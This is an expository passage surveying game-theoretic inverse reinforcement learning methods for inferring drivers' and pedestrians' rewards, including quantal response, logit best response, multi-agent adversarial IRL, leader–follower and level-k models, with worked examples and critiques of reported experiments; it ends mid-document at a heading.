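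The concept is also useful when the rewards are already known. *Modelling Competitive Behaviors in Autonomous Driving Under Generative World Model* uses a looser version, coarse correlated equilibrium, to describe dangerous encounters between vehicles. In this version, players decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it.

### Drivers who make mistakes and expect them

Laboratory experiments on route choice gave transport researchers a reason to stop assuming that drivers always choose the best route. *Is Equilibrium in Transport Pure Nash, Mixed or Stochastic?* summarises these experiments and reports that Nash equilibria without randomisation explain people's choices poorly, while mixed equilibria fit the overall totals better but do not capture how much the choices vary.

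Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its usual logit form, it applies the precision formula to both drivers at once. Driver i chooses action a with probability

πᵢ(a) = exp(λ Σ πⱼ(c) uᵢ(a, c)) / Σ exp(λ Σ πⱼ(c) uᵢ(a′, c)),

where the inner sums run over the other driver's actions c and the outer sum in the denominator runs over all of driver i's own actions a′. The other driver's probabilities πⱼ appear on the right, and πᵢ appears in the same way in the equation for πⱼ. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that satisfies both equations, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

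Suppose b = 3 and λ = 1, and each driver expects the other to stop half the time. Going is then worth 3.5 and stopping 2.5, so each driver goes 73% of the time. They therefore stop only 27% of the time, less often than expected. If each now expects the other to stop 27% of the time, they go only 52% of the time and so stop more often than expected. The equation holds when drivers go 62% of the time and expect others to stop 38% of the time. At λ = 5 they go 71% of the time, and as λ grows the figure approaches 75%, the rate in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

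Quantal response equilibrium allows drivers to make imperfect choices but still requires them to have correct expectations about others. This combination is slightly strange, because it assumes that a driver who often picks the worse of two actions knows exactly how often other drivers do the same. Models that limit the depth of reasoning do not require correct expectations.

The allowance for error has a large effect on the inferred reward. If drivers go 62% of the time, an analyst who assumes the mixed Nash equilibrium will conclude that b is about 1.7, while one who assumes a quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1 will conclude that b is 3. Other values of λ give other values of b, so the 62% alone can't determine both.

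Error also doesn't always eliminate multiple equilibria. At b = 1, the crossing game has a single quantal response equilibrium when λ is at most 2, in which each driver goes half the time. At λ = 5 there are two more, in which one driver goes and the other stops, each about 99% of the time. An analyst then has the same trouble choosing among equilibria as with Nash equilibrium.

Bergerson describes one application to drivers who compete for passengers. With complete data, the method's error, measured as a ratio of mismatched distance, was 0.22 and 0.33 in two trials, compared with 0.94 and 1.08 for the better of two baselines. When 10% of the data was missing, the method's error rose to 0.41 and 0.54. However, searching a city for passengers is a much slower interaction than negotiating a merge, and drivers have their whole working lives to learn what their competitors do.

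### Multi-agent adversarial IRL

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) applies noisy choice to Markov games by defining a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. The definition uses a hypothetical process in which, at each moment of the game, the players keep revising their actions before anyone moves. Each revision is a noisy best response to the others' current actions that accounts for future rewards. The equilibrium is the joint distribution of actions that this process settles into.

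That distribution usually has no simple formula, so Yu and colleagues replace the joint likelihood with a pseudolikelihood, which is the product of each player's probability of acting as they did given what the others did. They prove that, with enough data from such an equilibrium, the two give the same estimates.

Suppose that in 220 encounters of the crossing game, both drivers stop 10 times, each driver goes alone 90 times, and both go 30 times.

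1. When the other driver stopped, a driver went 90 times and stopped 10 times. The model puts the odds of going at exp(λb), so exp(λb) = 9.
2. When the other driver went, a driver went 30 times and stopped 90 times. Going into a collision costs one point compared with stopping, so the odds are exp(−λ), and exp(−λ) = ⅓.
3. Hence λ = log 3 ≈ 1.1 and λb = log 9 ≈ 2.2, which makes b equal to 2.

As with Nash equilibrium, the analyst can therefore fit each driver's reward separately, using the other driver's observed action. This treats each driver as having known the other's action when choosing. The example also separates b from λ only because the payoff table fixes the penalty for a collision at one point.

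For games too large to solve this way, Yu and colleagues train two functions per player against each other. One is a policy qᵢ that imitates the recorded player. The other, a discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from the recordings rather than from the policy:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ).

Training alternates between updating the score fᵢ, so that the discriminator can better tell recorded behaviour from the policy's, and updating the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. If training succeeds, qᵢ matches the recorded behaviour and fᵢ contains information about the reward.

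It can also contain something else. If a player gets an early bonus for reaching a promising position and pays it back later, the rewards change but the best behaviour doesn't. To keep such bonuses out of the estimate, Yu and colleagues write the score as

fᵢ = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts the future. The function hᵢ is there to absorb the bonuses, leaving gᵢ as the estimated reward.

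Yu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. Three agents had to reach three landmarks together, a speaker had to guide a listener to a landmark, and one agent had to reach a target while an opponent tried to keep it away. The demonstrations came from programs trained on the true rewards, so the researchers could check how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. The baseline was multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning, which also trains policies against discriminators but is designed only to copy behaviour.

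| Task | Linear correlation: adversarial IRL | Linear correlation: imitation baseline | Rank correlation: adversarial IRL | Rank correlation: imitation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.882 | 0.556 | 0.934 | 0.792 |
| Communication | 0.848 | 0.612 | 0.936 | 0.879 |
| Keep-away (average) | 0.694 | 0.445 | 0.721 | 0.538 |

The baseline's low scores are partly a result of its design. As its policy improves, its discriminator can no longer distinguish real actions from copies, and its output drifts towards 0.5 for everything. In navigation, its rewards correlated well with the true ones early in training and then got worse. The communication task shows most clearly that good imitation does not guarantee a good reward estimate, because the two methods behaved almost identically there, with average returns of −12.73 and −12.81 against the demonstrators' −12.71.

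*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) has since improved on these results. Its method values each action by averaging over what the other agents are likely to do, which is closer to quantal response equilibrium than using only what they actually did. It also no longer trains a policy against a discriminator. The method was tested in two games and at a simulated four-way intersection, where four cars speed up, slow down or hold their speed, and gain 2 points for arriving and lose 4 for colliding. It outperformed earlier multi-agent methods in average reward, reward recovery and the amount of data needed, often by a factor of two to five or more. Here, too, the demonstrators were trained programs.

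### Cyclists and pedestrians in Vancouver and New York

*Markov-game modeling of cyclist-pedestrian interactions in shared spaces* (Alsaleh and Sayed, 2021) also fitted the logistic stochastic best response model, using recordings of real cyclists and pedestrians in three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York City. It learned the road users' rewards with multi-agent adversarial IRL, then trained simulated road users to pursue them. The model predicted people's movements, and how they avoided one another, significantly more accurately than a single-agent method that treats everyone else as part of the surroundings.

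This is good evidence for modelling the interaction but weaker evidence for this particular equilibrium, because the single-agent baseline also represents rewards differently, using a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) where the multi-agent method uses neural networks. Alsaleh's thesis, *Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions* (2021), adds a second multi-agent model, based on Nash equilibrium, at the same sites and also finds that the multi-agent approach predicts much better than the single-agent one.

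The road users at those sites were pedestrians and cyclists, who can stop or swerve in ways that a car at a highway merge can't. Two further theses applied the method to situations closer to driving. Alsharif's *A comparative analysis of distracted and non-distracted pedestrian dynamics in urban intersections* studied pedestrians meeting vehicles at two Vancouver intersections, and Abu Khuzam's *What is the impact of jaywalking on pedestrian interaction behavior?* studied jaywalkers.

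### Reacting to the last encounter

Logit best response dynamics model adjustment as a process in which two players meet repeatedly. In each round, both choose simultaneously, using the precision formula and assuming that the other will repeat their last action. Each player needs to remember only the previous round, and needs no signal or knowledge of the other's strategy.

Let s be the probability that a driver goes after the other one stopped, and r the probability that a driver goes after the other one went. In the long run, the share of rounds g in which a driver goes must reproduce itself:

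g = (1 − g)s + gr, so g = s / (1 + s − r).

With b = 3 and λ = 1, s is 0.95 and r is 0.27, so drivers go 57% of the time.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues prove that the process always settles into a single long-run (stationary) distribution. As long as λ is finite, every action has some chance of occurring, so any pair of actions can follow any other, and the effect of the starting point fades exponentially fast. Each set of rewards and precisions therefore gives a single prediction, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between equilibria.

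That prediction needn't be close to a Nash equilibrium, even for very precise drivers. With b = 3, drivers go 75% of the time in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but the predicted share who go never rises much above 57% and falls back towards one half as λ grows. Very precise drivers respond almost perfectly to what the other did last time, so two who both stopped will both go next time, then both stop again.

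The stationary distribution also can't represent a right-of-way rule. Each driver's next action depends on the other's last one. If the last actions were independent, the next ones will be too, so the long-run probability of any pair of actions is the product of the two drivers' separate probabilities. The model can represent one driver who usually goes and another who usually stops, but not two drivers who each go half the time and never together.

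It is also unclear what "last time" should mean for strangers at an intersection. The process could describe drivers inching forward within one encounter. But the estimator of Aguirre Salazar and colleagues treats the recorded pairs of actions as independent draws from the settled distribution, which fits a long history of separate encounters better.

### Testing the estimators on simulated traffic

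In January 2026, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared three ways of inferring rewards in games with two players and two actions. They fitted the logit best response model and correlated equilibrium by maximum likelihood. For the first, they estimated each player's reward weights and precision together. For the second, they used a result that every correlated equilibrium of a 2×2 coordination or chicken game is a mixture of five basic ones. Their baseline was a 2013 method by Bestick and colleagues, who developed it separately from Waugh's method of the same name, inverse correlated equilibrium. Bestick's method searches for rewards under which the recorded frequencies roughly satisfy the correlated equilibrium inequalities.

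In the crossing game with b = 1, the five basic equilibria are the two in which one driver always goes, the mixed Nash equilibrium, the one-third distribution, and the bad signal that never tells both to stop. The estimator fits the rewards and a mixture of these equilibria together. This makes it flexible, but if the data had the one-third frequencies, every b from 0 to 1 would fit perfectly with a suitable mixture.

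The first experiment used a synthetic game of chicken in which one player's true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's were 0.4 and 0.6. The second used a traffic game built in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with two cars approaching an uncontrolled intersection at right angles. Its rewards depend on how soon each car will arrive and how close together the two arrive. In both experiments, the recorded actions came from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated weights.

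| Method | Chicken: 500 samples | Chicken: 1,000 | Chicken: 2,000 | Traffic: 500 samples | Traffic: 1,000 | Traffic: 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 baseline | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Correlated equilibrium, maximum likelihood | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Logit best response | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.043 |

In the game of chicken, no method did much better with 500 samples than guessing 0.5 for every weight, which would give an error of 0.15. Only the correlated-equilibrium estimator improved clearly with more data. The logit estimator's error jumped at 1,000 samples, where its fitted precision rose to 2 for both players. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues suggest that high precision made the estimator more sensitive to sampling noise.

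In the traffic game, setting every weight to zero would give an error of 0.125, and the baseline barely beat that. The correlated-equilibrium estimator, which had the advantage of a correct model, did much better. So did the logit estimator, even though its model was wrong for these data.

A third experiment added an explicit signal. In each of 500 encounters, every simulated driver privately received a recommendation and followed it. The correlated-equilibrium estimator predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 41.8% for the baseline. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues didn't include the logit method in this comparison.

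The fourth experiment was the only one in which the cars made their own decisions. SUMO simulated 500 encounters without any signal, and the logit model predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. Its accuracy was the same with both precisions fixed at 1 as with fitted values of 1 and 3, although the fitted version matched the overall frequencies more closely. Every precision reported in the experiments is 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, which suggests a search over a short list of values, so the difference between 1 and 3 may not mean much.

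Aguirre Salazar and colleagues conclude that the logit model fits uncoordinated traffic better than the correlated-equilibrium methods, which they say fitted it poorly, but they give no accuracy figures for those methods. The fitted mixture still makes sense, because without a signal the correlated-equilibrium estimator put all its weight on the mixed Nash equilibrium, the basic equilibrium in which both drivers randomise independently.

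SUMO's cars follow programmed rules with some random variation, so the 72.6% measures how well the logit model reproduces those rules. It isn't evidence about human drivers, who may have learned a local custom, misread the other car or waved it through.

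## Fixing in advance who leads and who follows

In many encounters, one driver commits first and the other adapts. A car already on a roundabout keeps going, and a driver waiting to enter looks for a gap behind it. Leader–follower models build in this order by treating the encounter as a Stackelberg game. The leader chooses an action, anticipating that the follower will see it and play a best response.

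With a fixed order, the crossing game has only one solution. Suppose driver 1 leads. If driver 1 goes, driver 2 gets 1 point for stopping and 0 for going, so driver 2 stops. If driver 1 stops, driver 2 goes. Driver 1 therefore gets 4 + b by going and 1 by stopping, so driver 1 goes. This is true for every positive b, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between equilibria, but also can't learn the size of b from who goes first.

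A driver gains an advantage by leading. In the toy merge with approach speeds, each driver's cost was the squared gap between their actual and desired speeds, plus the product of the two drivers' speeds, x₁x₂. Two drivers who both wanted to travel at 12 metres per second approached at 8 in the Nash equilibrium. If driver 1 leads instead, driver 2 will respond with x₂ = 12 − x₁/2. Given this response, driver 1 minimises their cost by choosing x₁ = 12, and driver 2 slows to 6.

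### Learning one driver's reward at a time

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, wanted automated cars to plan around how human drivers would react to them. They assumed that the human takes the automated car's plan as fixed and responds to it as well as possible, so the car leads and the human never tries to influence it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gave three reasons why this group did not model the human as playing a Nash equilibrium: equilibria are too hard to compute, there may be many of them, and people don't make everyday decisions that way.

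To plan this way, the car needs the human's reward function. The learning step uses the maximum entropy formula for taxi routes, with the other car's trajectory added as a known quantity:

P(ζ₁ | ζ₂, θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ₁, ζ₂)) / ∫ exp(θ·f(ζ, ζ₂)) dζ,

where ζ₁ is the human's trajectory and ζ₂ the other car's. The integral runs over everything the human could have done, while ζ₂ stays as recorded. The analyst therefore has a single-agent problem and no game to solve.

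*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes data from one person driving among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. Those cars didn't react to the driver, so that part of the simplification was true. The formula also assumes that the driver knew where the cars would go. Sadigh first makes the weaker assumption that the human extrapolates the car's plan from its past actions, then replaces this guess with the actual plan, reasoning that people can extrapolate well over a short horizon.

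Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to 134 recorded merges between human drivers on Interstate 80 in California. They learned the merging driver's cost given the through driver's future trajectory, and the through driver's cost given the merging driver's. Each driver is therefore a follower, and neither expects the other to react. Without noise, two drivers who each respond optimally to the other's actual trajectory are in an open-loop Nash equilibrium. The method avoids computing that equilibrium, but its assumptions about the two drivers are not much weaker than assuming equilibrium.

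Sun and colleagues split each driver's choice into two levels. The merging driver first decides whether to go ahead of the other car or behind it, and the through driver decides whether to pass or yield. Each then chooses a detailed trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is

Σ P(decision | ζ₂) × p(ζ₁ | decision, ζ₂),

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. The weights differ between decisions, because a driver who merges behind may care more about comfort and less about speed.

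The integral over trajectories is still a problem, so they approximate the cost by a quadratic function around each recorded trajectory. This turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known formula, and the fitting comes down to minimising the sum over recordings of

gᵀH⁻¹g − log |H|,

where g is the slope of the cost at the recorded trajectory and H is its curvature. Good weights put the recorded trajectory near the bottom of a steep valley, where any departure from it would raise the cost.

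Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term for drivers who merge ahead. It measures how much the manoeuvre raises the through driver's cost above a default level, so a merging driver can care about inconveniencing the through driver. But the calculation holds the through driver's trajectory fixed, so the merging driver can't expect the other driver to make room.

The fitted model predicted trajectories from held-out merges with an average error of 0.62 metres. It also beat a neural network and a hidden Markov model on an overall score for predicting the drivers' decisions (0.205, against 0.236 and 0.255, where lower is better), because it gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer dangers. It did worst on the component that measures how much probability each method gave to what happened, at 0.112 against 0.056 and 0.070. The model takes the other car's future trajectory as an input, which makes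 the task easier than predicting both drivers at once.

### Where fixed roles are convincing

The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation and works directly with continuous trajectories. Tian and colleagues, who model how each driver reasons about the other, had to represent a two-car merge as a grid of 250,000 states and repeatedly compute policies over it.

Fixed roles also describe some traffic well. A driver following another car on a single-lane road responds to it and has little influence over it. At a yield sign, one driver has to give way and the other can carry on. In such cases, an analyst can assign the roles from the road layout without a theory of how drivers negotiate. Assigning roles is harder at merges, where Li and colleagues found that the two drivers often change speed almost simultaneously.

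The assumption is easiest to defend when the leader is an automated car, because its software has the car's plan, can reasonably model a human as responding to it, and can carry it out. Sadigh tested this with ten people in a driving simulator. When the car planned to slow them down, it merged in front of them and they slowed. When it planned to let them cross an intersection first, it backed up slightly, and significantly more of them went first. The drivers responded in the predicted direction, but not exactly as a simulated driver following the model did.

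This is evidence that people respond to a car that takes the lead, but not that the reward-learning step is accurate, since a rough reward function may be enough to predict that someone will brake when a car pulls in front of them. Sadigh also accepts that the model would work badly in adversarial situations.

### What a follower is supposed to know

Sun and colleagues fit five-second trajectories, so in their formula each driver knows what the other will do for the next five seconds. In Khakpour and colleagues' model, drivers instead respond to where the others were a moment earlier.

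The known-trajectory method distorts the inferred weights because it replaces what the driver expected with what happened. The merging driver in the earlier example has a safety weight of 2 but expects to lose only 1.6 by going, because the other car might yield. If the other car held its speed, the method treats that as having been certain, so a weight of 1.6 is enough to explain the driver's caution. If it yielded, the method treats going as safe, and no safety weight can explain the driver's hesitation. The fit then has to attribute the hesitation to a mistake or a weak desire for progress.

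Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded future with a forecast when learning rewards. Accuracy fell on the training data but was similar on new scenes. With a forecast, the modeled driver no longer has perfect foresight, but the other car still doesn't react to what the driver does.

That second omission matters for any driver who actually leads. Suppose the recorded speeds in the toy merge are 12 for driver 1 and 6 for driver 2. The table shows the desired speeds an analyst would infer under three assumptions.

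| Assumption | Driver 1's desired speed | Driver 2's desired speed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 leads | 12 | 12 |
| Each takes the other's speed as given | 15 | 12 |
| Driver 2 leads | 15 | 10.5 |

If driver 1 really led, both drivers wanted the same speed, and driver 1 went faster only by relying on driver 2 to slow down. The known-trajectory method, in the middle row, can't represent this, so it infers that driver 1 wanted to go faster than driver 2. Reversing the roles exaggerates the inferred difference further.

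All three rows fit the recording perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from a single encounter like this who led. That takes more information, such as the timing of the drivers' actions or several encounters in which the same preferences apply. In *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2023), Hamzah Khan and David Fridovich-Keil proposed a filter that updates its estimate of which of two agents is leading as an encounter unfolds. In simulated driving scenarios, its estimates matched what right-of-way rules would suggest.

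### When the drivers exchange roles

Roles can also change during an encounter. In the recorded merge from China, both drivers speed up at first. A natural reading is that the merging driver then starts to give way, but takes the lead once the through driver slows.

No fixed assignment of leader and follower explains the whole sequence. If the through driver always leads, they have no reason to slow down for a car that was already backing off, unless they like going slower. If the merging driver always leads, it is unclear why they eased off when they could have counted on the through driver to yield.

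Assuming that each driver knows the other's trajectory and responds to it doesn't help. Under that assumption, the merging driver eases off even though he knows a gap is about to open, so he appears to have little interest in making progress. The through driver speeds up even though she knows a car is about to cut in, so she appears careless about safety. Both may have ordinary preferences and have been unsure what the other would do.

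Tian and colleagues argue that analysts who assign roles beforehand have to select their recordings carefully. When Tian's team fitted such a model to real merges, the through driver's weights converged to two different sets of values depending on where the fitting started. Selecting only recordings with clear roles would reduce the problem, but it would also exclude many of the encounters in which drivers influence each other most, and rewards learned from the remaining recordings may not apply to those encounters.

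### Letting every agent respond

*General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) keeps the quadratic approximation that makes the single-agent method fast but lets all the agents respond to one another. "General-sum" means each agent has its own reward, so their interests may partly conflict. The agents also act imperfectly.

The method works backwards through each recording:

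1. Approximate every agent's reward by a quadratic function near the recorded trajectories, and the motion by linear equations.
2. At the last time step, find each agent's average action. Each average depends on the others', so the method solves one set of linear equations for all of them together.
3. Work out how valuable each situation at the previous step is to each agent, given how everyone will act afterwards, and repeat until the start of the recording.
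4. Calculate how likely the recorded actions were, and adjust the reward weights to make them more likely.

No driver knows the others' actions in advance, and the result is a kind of quantal response equilibrium, computed only near the recorded behaviour. The method therefore doesn't have to search for other equilibria, such as one in which the other car goes first. It is also quick, taking about 160 milliseconds on one processor core to compute the policies for 500 data points.

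In three simulated games, Neumeyer and colleagues compared their method with the single-agent version, which treats the other agent as a moving obstacle. The demonstrations came from programs trained on known rewards.

In the first game, two agents approach an intersection on different roads. Both methods inferred only how much the agents dislike being close to each other, with the other weights fixed at their true values. The single-agent method did almost as well as the new one, and both fitted the behaviour much better than a model without interaction. Neither recovered the exact weight, partly because the quadratic approximation doesn't quite match a penalty for closeness that fades with distance.

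The second game has two agents on the same line. Agent 2 likes to be near agent 1, and agent 1 wants agent 2 to reach a certain place, so agent 1 goes there and agent 2 follows. The single-agent method could not infer what agent 1 wanted because it treats agent 2's path as fixed. Agent 1's reward for where agent 2 ends up is then the same whatever agent 1 does, so it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the likelihood by the same number and cancels out. Every weight on that reward therefore fits equally well. The multi-agent method recovered weights close to the true ones, and very close when all the rewards were quadratic.

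In the third game, one agent moves towards the other to push it to a desired position. The rewards that the single-agent method inferred produced an agent that stood still, while those from the multi-agent method produced behaviour close to the original.

Driving has versions of all three games. Two drivers who mainly want to avoid each other resemble the agents at the intersection, where the simplification did little harm. A driver who edges sideways to make someone back off is more like the agent that pushes. However, all the demonstrators in these games were programs whose noisy choices fitted the multi-agent method's assumptions. That method lets drivers influence each other, but it again requires them to have correct expectations about how others will behave.

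## Inferring how many steps ahead each driver reasons

Level-k models allow drivers to be wrong about each other, so they can describe two drivers who both hesitate at a merge or both go for the same gap. A level-1 driver expects to meet someone who doesn't think about other drivers, a level-2 driver expects to meet a level-1 driver, and so on. The level is the number of steps in a driver's reasoning about another driver, not how many seconds ahead the driver plans.

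Tian and colleagues wanted to infer the number of steps each driver reasons ahead, which they call the driver's intelligence level, from recordings along with the reward weights. They chose the quantal version of the model, in which every response is noisy. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown had found in 2017 that this version predicted people's choices especially well in games where everyone moves once, at the same time. In a merge, by contrast, drivers can watch each other for several seconds and change their minds.

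### Building the levels

The model needs a starting point, the level-0 policy. Tian and colleagues' level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and favours whatever gives the best immediate reward. Each higher level then follows from the one below it. For a level-k driver, the value of taking action a in state s is

Qₖ(s, a) = E[R(s′) + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, γ discounts the future, and the maximum runs over the driver's next actions a′. The expectation runs over what the other driver might do, according to the level k−1 policy. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of acting well afterwards. A computer can solve it by starting with a guess for Qₖ and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

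The usual precision formula then converts these values into action probabilities, which form the level-k policy. Because the analyst already knows the level k−1 policy, each level is a single-agent problem, and there is no need to find an equilibrium or choose among several. The model still assumes that drivers know a lot about each other. They know each other's reward weights, and each assumes that the other has the same precision as their own.

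In the crossing game with b = 1, a level-0 driver treats the other car as stopped, so going is worth 5 and stopping is worth 4. The table gives the probability that a driver at each level goes.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 73% | 99% |
| Level 1 | 39% | 1% |
| Level 2 | 56% | 99% |
| Level 3 | 47% | 1% |

At λ = 1, the probabilities converge to 50%, which is the quantal response equilibrium. At λ = 5, they keep alternating. A level-1 driver gives way because they expect the other driver to go, and a level-2 driver goes because they expect the other to give way. If these two meet, they cross smoothly without any convention or signal. But a higher level doesn't guarantee better driving, since two level-1 drivers will both stop, while two level-2 drivers will both go and probably crash.

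### Learning levels and rewards together

The analyst can't observe either the levels or the reward weights. Tian and colleagues' algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and improves it as follows:

1. Compute each driver's policy at every level, from level 0 upwards.
2. In the same order, compute how each policy would change if the weights changed slightly.
3. Go through each recording and update the probability of each level after every action.
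4. Calculate the log-likelihood of the recording at each level, and average these using the probabilities from step 3.
5. Adjust the weights in the direction that raises the total over all recordings, and return to step 1 until they settle.

Step 2 requires derivatives, but the maximum in the Bellman equation has no derivative where two actions tie. Tian and colleagues replace the maximum with (Σ Q^κ)^(1/κ), a smooth function that approaches it as κ grows. The derivatives then satisfy a Bellman-like equation, which the computer can solve in the same way as the original.

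This step also makes one driver's behaviour informative about the other's reward. Suppose that in the crossing game b = 1 for both drivers and λ = 1, and driver 1, at level 1, stops. Raising driver 1's benefit from going first would lower the log-probability of that stop at a rate of 0.10. Raising driver 2's benefit would increase it at a rate of 0.15, because driver 1 would then expect driver 2 to go more often. The algorithm therefore slightly lowers its estimate of driver 1's benefit and slightly raises its estimate of driver 2's.

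Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. All levels start out equally likely, and each action multiplies the probability of a level by how likely that level made the action. Suppose there are only two candidate levels, and the current weights imply that a level-1 driver yields with probability 0.2 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.7. After the driver yields once, the probability of level 2 is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78.

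After a second yield, it is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04) = 0.92.

In step 4, the level-2 log-likelihood now counts for 92% of the average and the level-1 log-likelihood for 8%. So the adjustment mostly moves the reward weights toward values that would make a level-2 driver yield. New weights change the yielding probabilities, so the algorithm has to recompute its beliefs about the driver's level in every round.

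### An approximation that favours distinct levels

If an analyst doesn't know a driver's level, the standard way to score the weights is the marginal likelihood, which averages the probability of the recording over the levels before taking the logarithm:

log P(ξ) = log Σ P(k) P(ξ | k),

where ξ is the recording, P(k) is the starting probability of level k, and every term depends on the reward weights. Tian and colleagues instead take the logarithm first and then average over the inferred levels:

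Σ P(k | ξ) log P(ξ | k).

They call this an approximation, and it can be quite rough. In the example above, two yields have probability 0.04 at level 1 and 0.49 at level 2. The marginal likelihood is 0.265, and its natural logarithm is −1.33. Averaging the two log-likelihoods with weights of 0.075 and 0.925 gives −0.90 instead.

Bayes' rule explains the gap. It implies that log P(ξ | k) equals log P(ξ) plus log[P(k | ξ)/P(k)], so averaging over the inferred levels gives

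log P(ξ) + Σ P(k | ξ) log[P(k | ξ)/P(k)].

The extra term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the recording changes the analyst's beliefs about the level. It is zero if the recording gives no information about the level, and largest if the recording makes the level certain. The approximation therefore gives a bonus to reward weights that make the levels easy to tell apart.

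This bonus can change which weights score highest. Suppose a rival set of weights implies that drivers at both levels yield with probability 0.52. The marginal likelihood of two yields is then 0.270, slightly better than the original weights' 0.265. But the rival weights get no bonus, so their approximate score is −1.31, worse than the original weights' −0.90. The bias matters less in longer recordings, because the bonus for each driver cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of levels, while the rest of the score grows in magnitude with every action.

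The bonus arises because Tian and colleagues also differentiate the beliefs about levels when working out how to adjust the weights. A simple remedy is to treat those beliefs as fixed during this step, so that each adjustment follows the slope of the exact marginal likelihood.

Three of the same researchers earlier used the exact form, which averages over the levels at every step before taking the logarithm, in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020). In the example, the average probability is 0.45 for the first yield and 0.589 for the second, which multiply to 0.265. They tested the method on 100 simulated encounters in which two people left a room by different doors and also weighed risks unevenly. It identified one person's level correctly 86% of the time and the other's 92%. The simulated people followed the level-k model exactly, so real drivers' levels are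 probably harder to identify.

### The merging test

Tian and colleagues first tested their algorithm on simulated Pac-Man players and simulated drivers in a merge, with 30 encounters of each kind. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones, and the algorithm did better than two baselines. The researchers treat this comparison only as a sanity check, because the simulated players and drivers reasoned exactly as the algorithm assumed.

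The more interesting test used the 45 recorded merges from China, 30 for learning and 15 for testing. Tian and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One assumed that every driver is at level 1. The other used fixed leader–follower roles, with each driver responding to the other's known trajectory. All three methods used the same features for progress, comfort and safety, and each recreated the test merges using the rewards it had learned.

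| | Levels inferred | Everyone at level 1 | Leader–follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the recorded trajectories | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
| Share of yield decisions matched | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

In the difficult merge where both drivers speed up at first, the method with inferred levels recreated the recorded sequence. In the level-1 version, both drivers tried to give way, as one would expect if each thought the other was about to go ahead without yielding, until the approaching end of the lane forced the merging driver to move. In the leader–follower version, each driver accommodated the other's recorded path, and the merging driver wrongly yielded.

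The methods also gave different estimates of what the drivers wanted. With inferred levels, only the through driver favoured progress and comfort, while the merging driver balanced both against safety. With the level-1 baseline, both drivers favoured safety and comfort. With the leader–follower baseline, the merging driver again favoured safety and comfort. Its two conflicting sets of weights for the through driver differed in emphasis, with one favouring safety and the other progress.

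Tian and colleagues find their weights plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to the others. They may be right, but the through drivers may instead have cared about safety as much as anyone and been confident that the other car would wait. The model can represent this confidence only if drivers at one of its levels expect the other driver to wait. Nobody asked these drivers what they wanted, so the learned weights can't be checked against true ones.

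### How much the comparison establishes

The result is good evidence that, at least at this merge, allowing drivers to reason to different depths works better than assuming that everyone reasons one step. It is weaker evidence about equilibrium models. Tian and colleagues criticise equilibrium methods, such as multi-agent adversarial IRL, for assuming unlimited intelligence, but they didn't test one on the merges. An equilibrium model with noisy choices might have done worse than theirs, or just as well.

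The sample was also small. Matching rates of 0.93, 0.73 and 0.60 would correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct merges out of 15. The lead over the level-1 baseline would then be only three merges, which could easily be luck. The trajectory distances also show a lead, which makes luck less likely, but they come from the same 15 merges at the same site.

It is also unclear how Tian and colleagues chose each driver's level when recreating the test merges. The result is more impressive if they chose the levels without looking at those merges. If they inferred the levels from them, their method had an advantage over the level-1 baseline, which had nothing to adjust.

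They attribute the better fit to flexibility, noting that their method explained the training data better even in the first few rounds of learning. But a more flexible model will often fit its training data better even when its account of people's reasoning is wrong. The test merges partly check for this. A stricter check would compare the method with a model that gives each driver an equally flexible hidden setting unrelated to reasoning, such as alertness.

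Tian and colleagues tested only two drivers at a time because the baselines were designed for pairs, but they point out that their equations work for any number. Adding drivers would greatly increase the computation, however. Their two-car merge needed 250,000 states, and describing a third car in the through lane in the same detail would multiply that by 250, to 62.5 million. They acknowledge that the method has trouble with continuous positions and controls, and suggest replacing the grid of states with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action.

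They also concede that a driver's level may change during an encounter. In the recordings, both drivers seemed to compete briefly at the start to reason at a higher level and so dominate the merge. They suggest letting the level vary over time, which they expect to make the learning even more flexible.

### Choosing the level-0 driver

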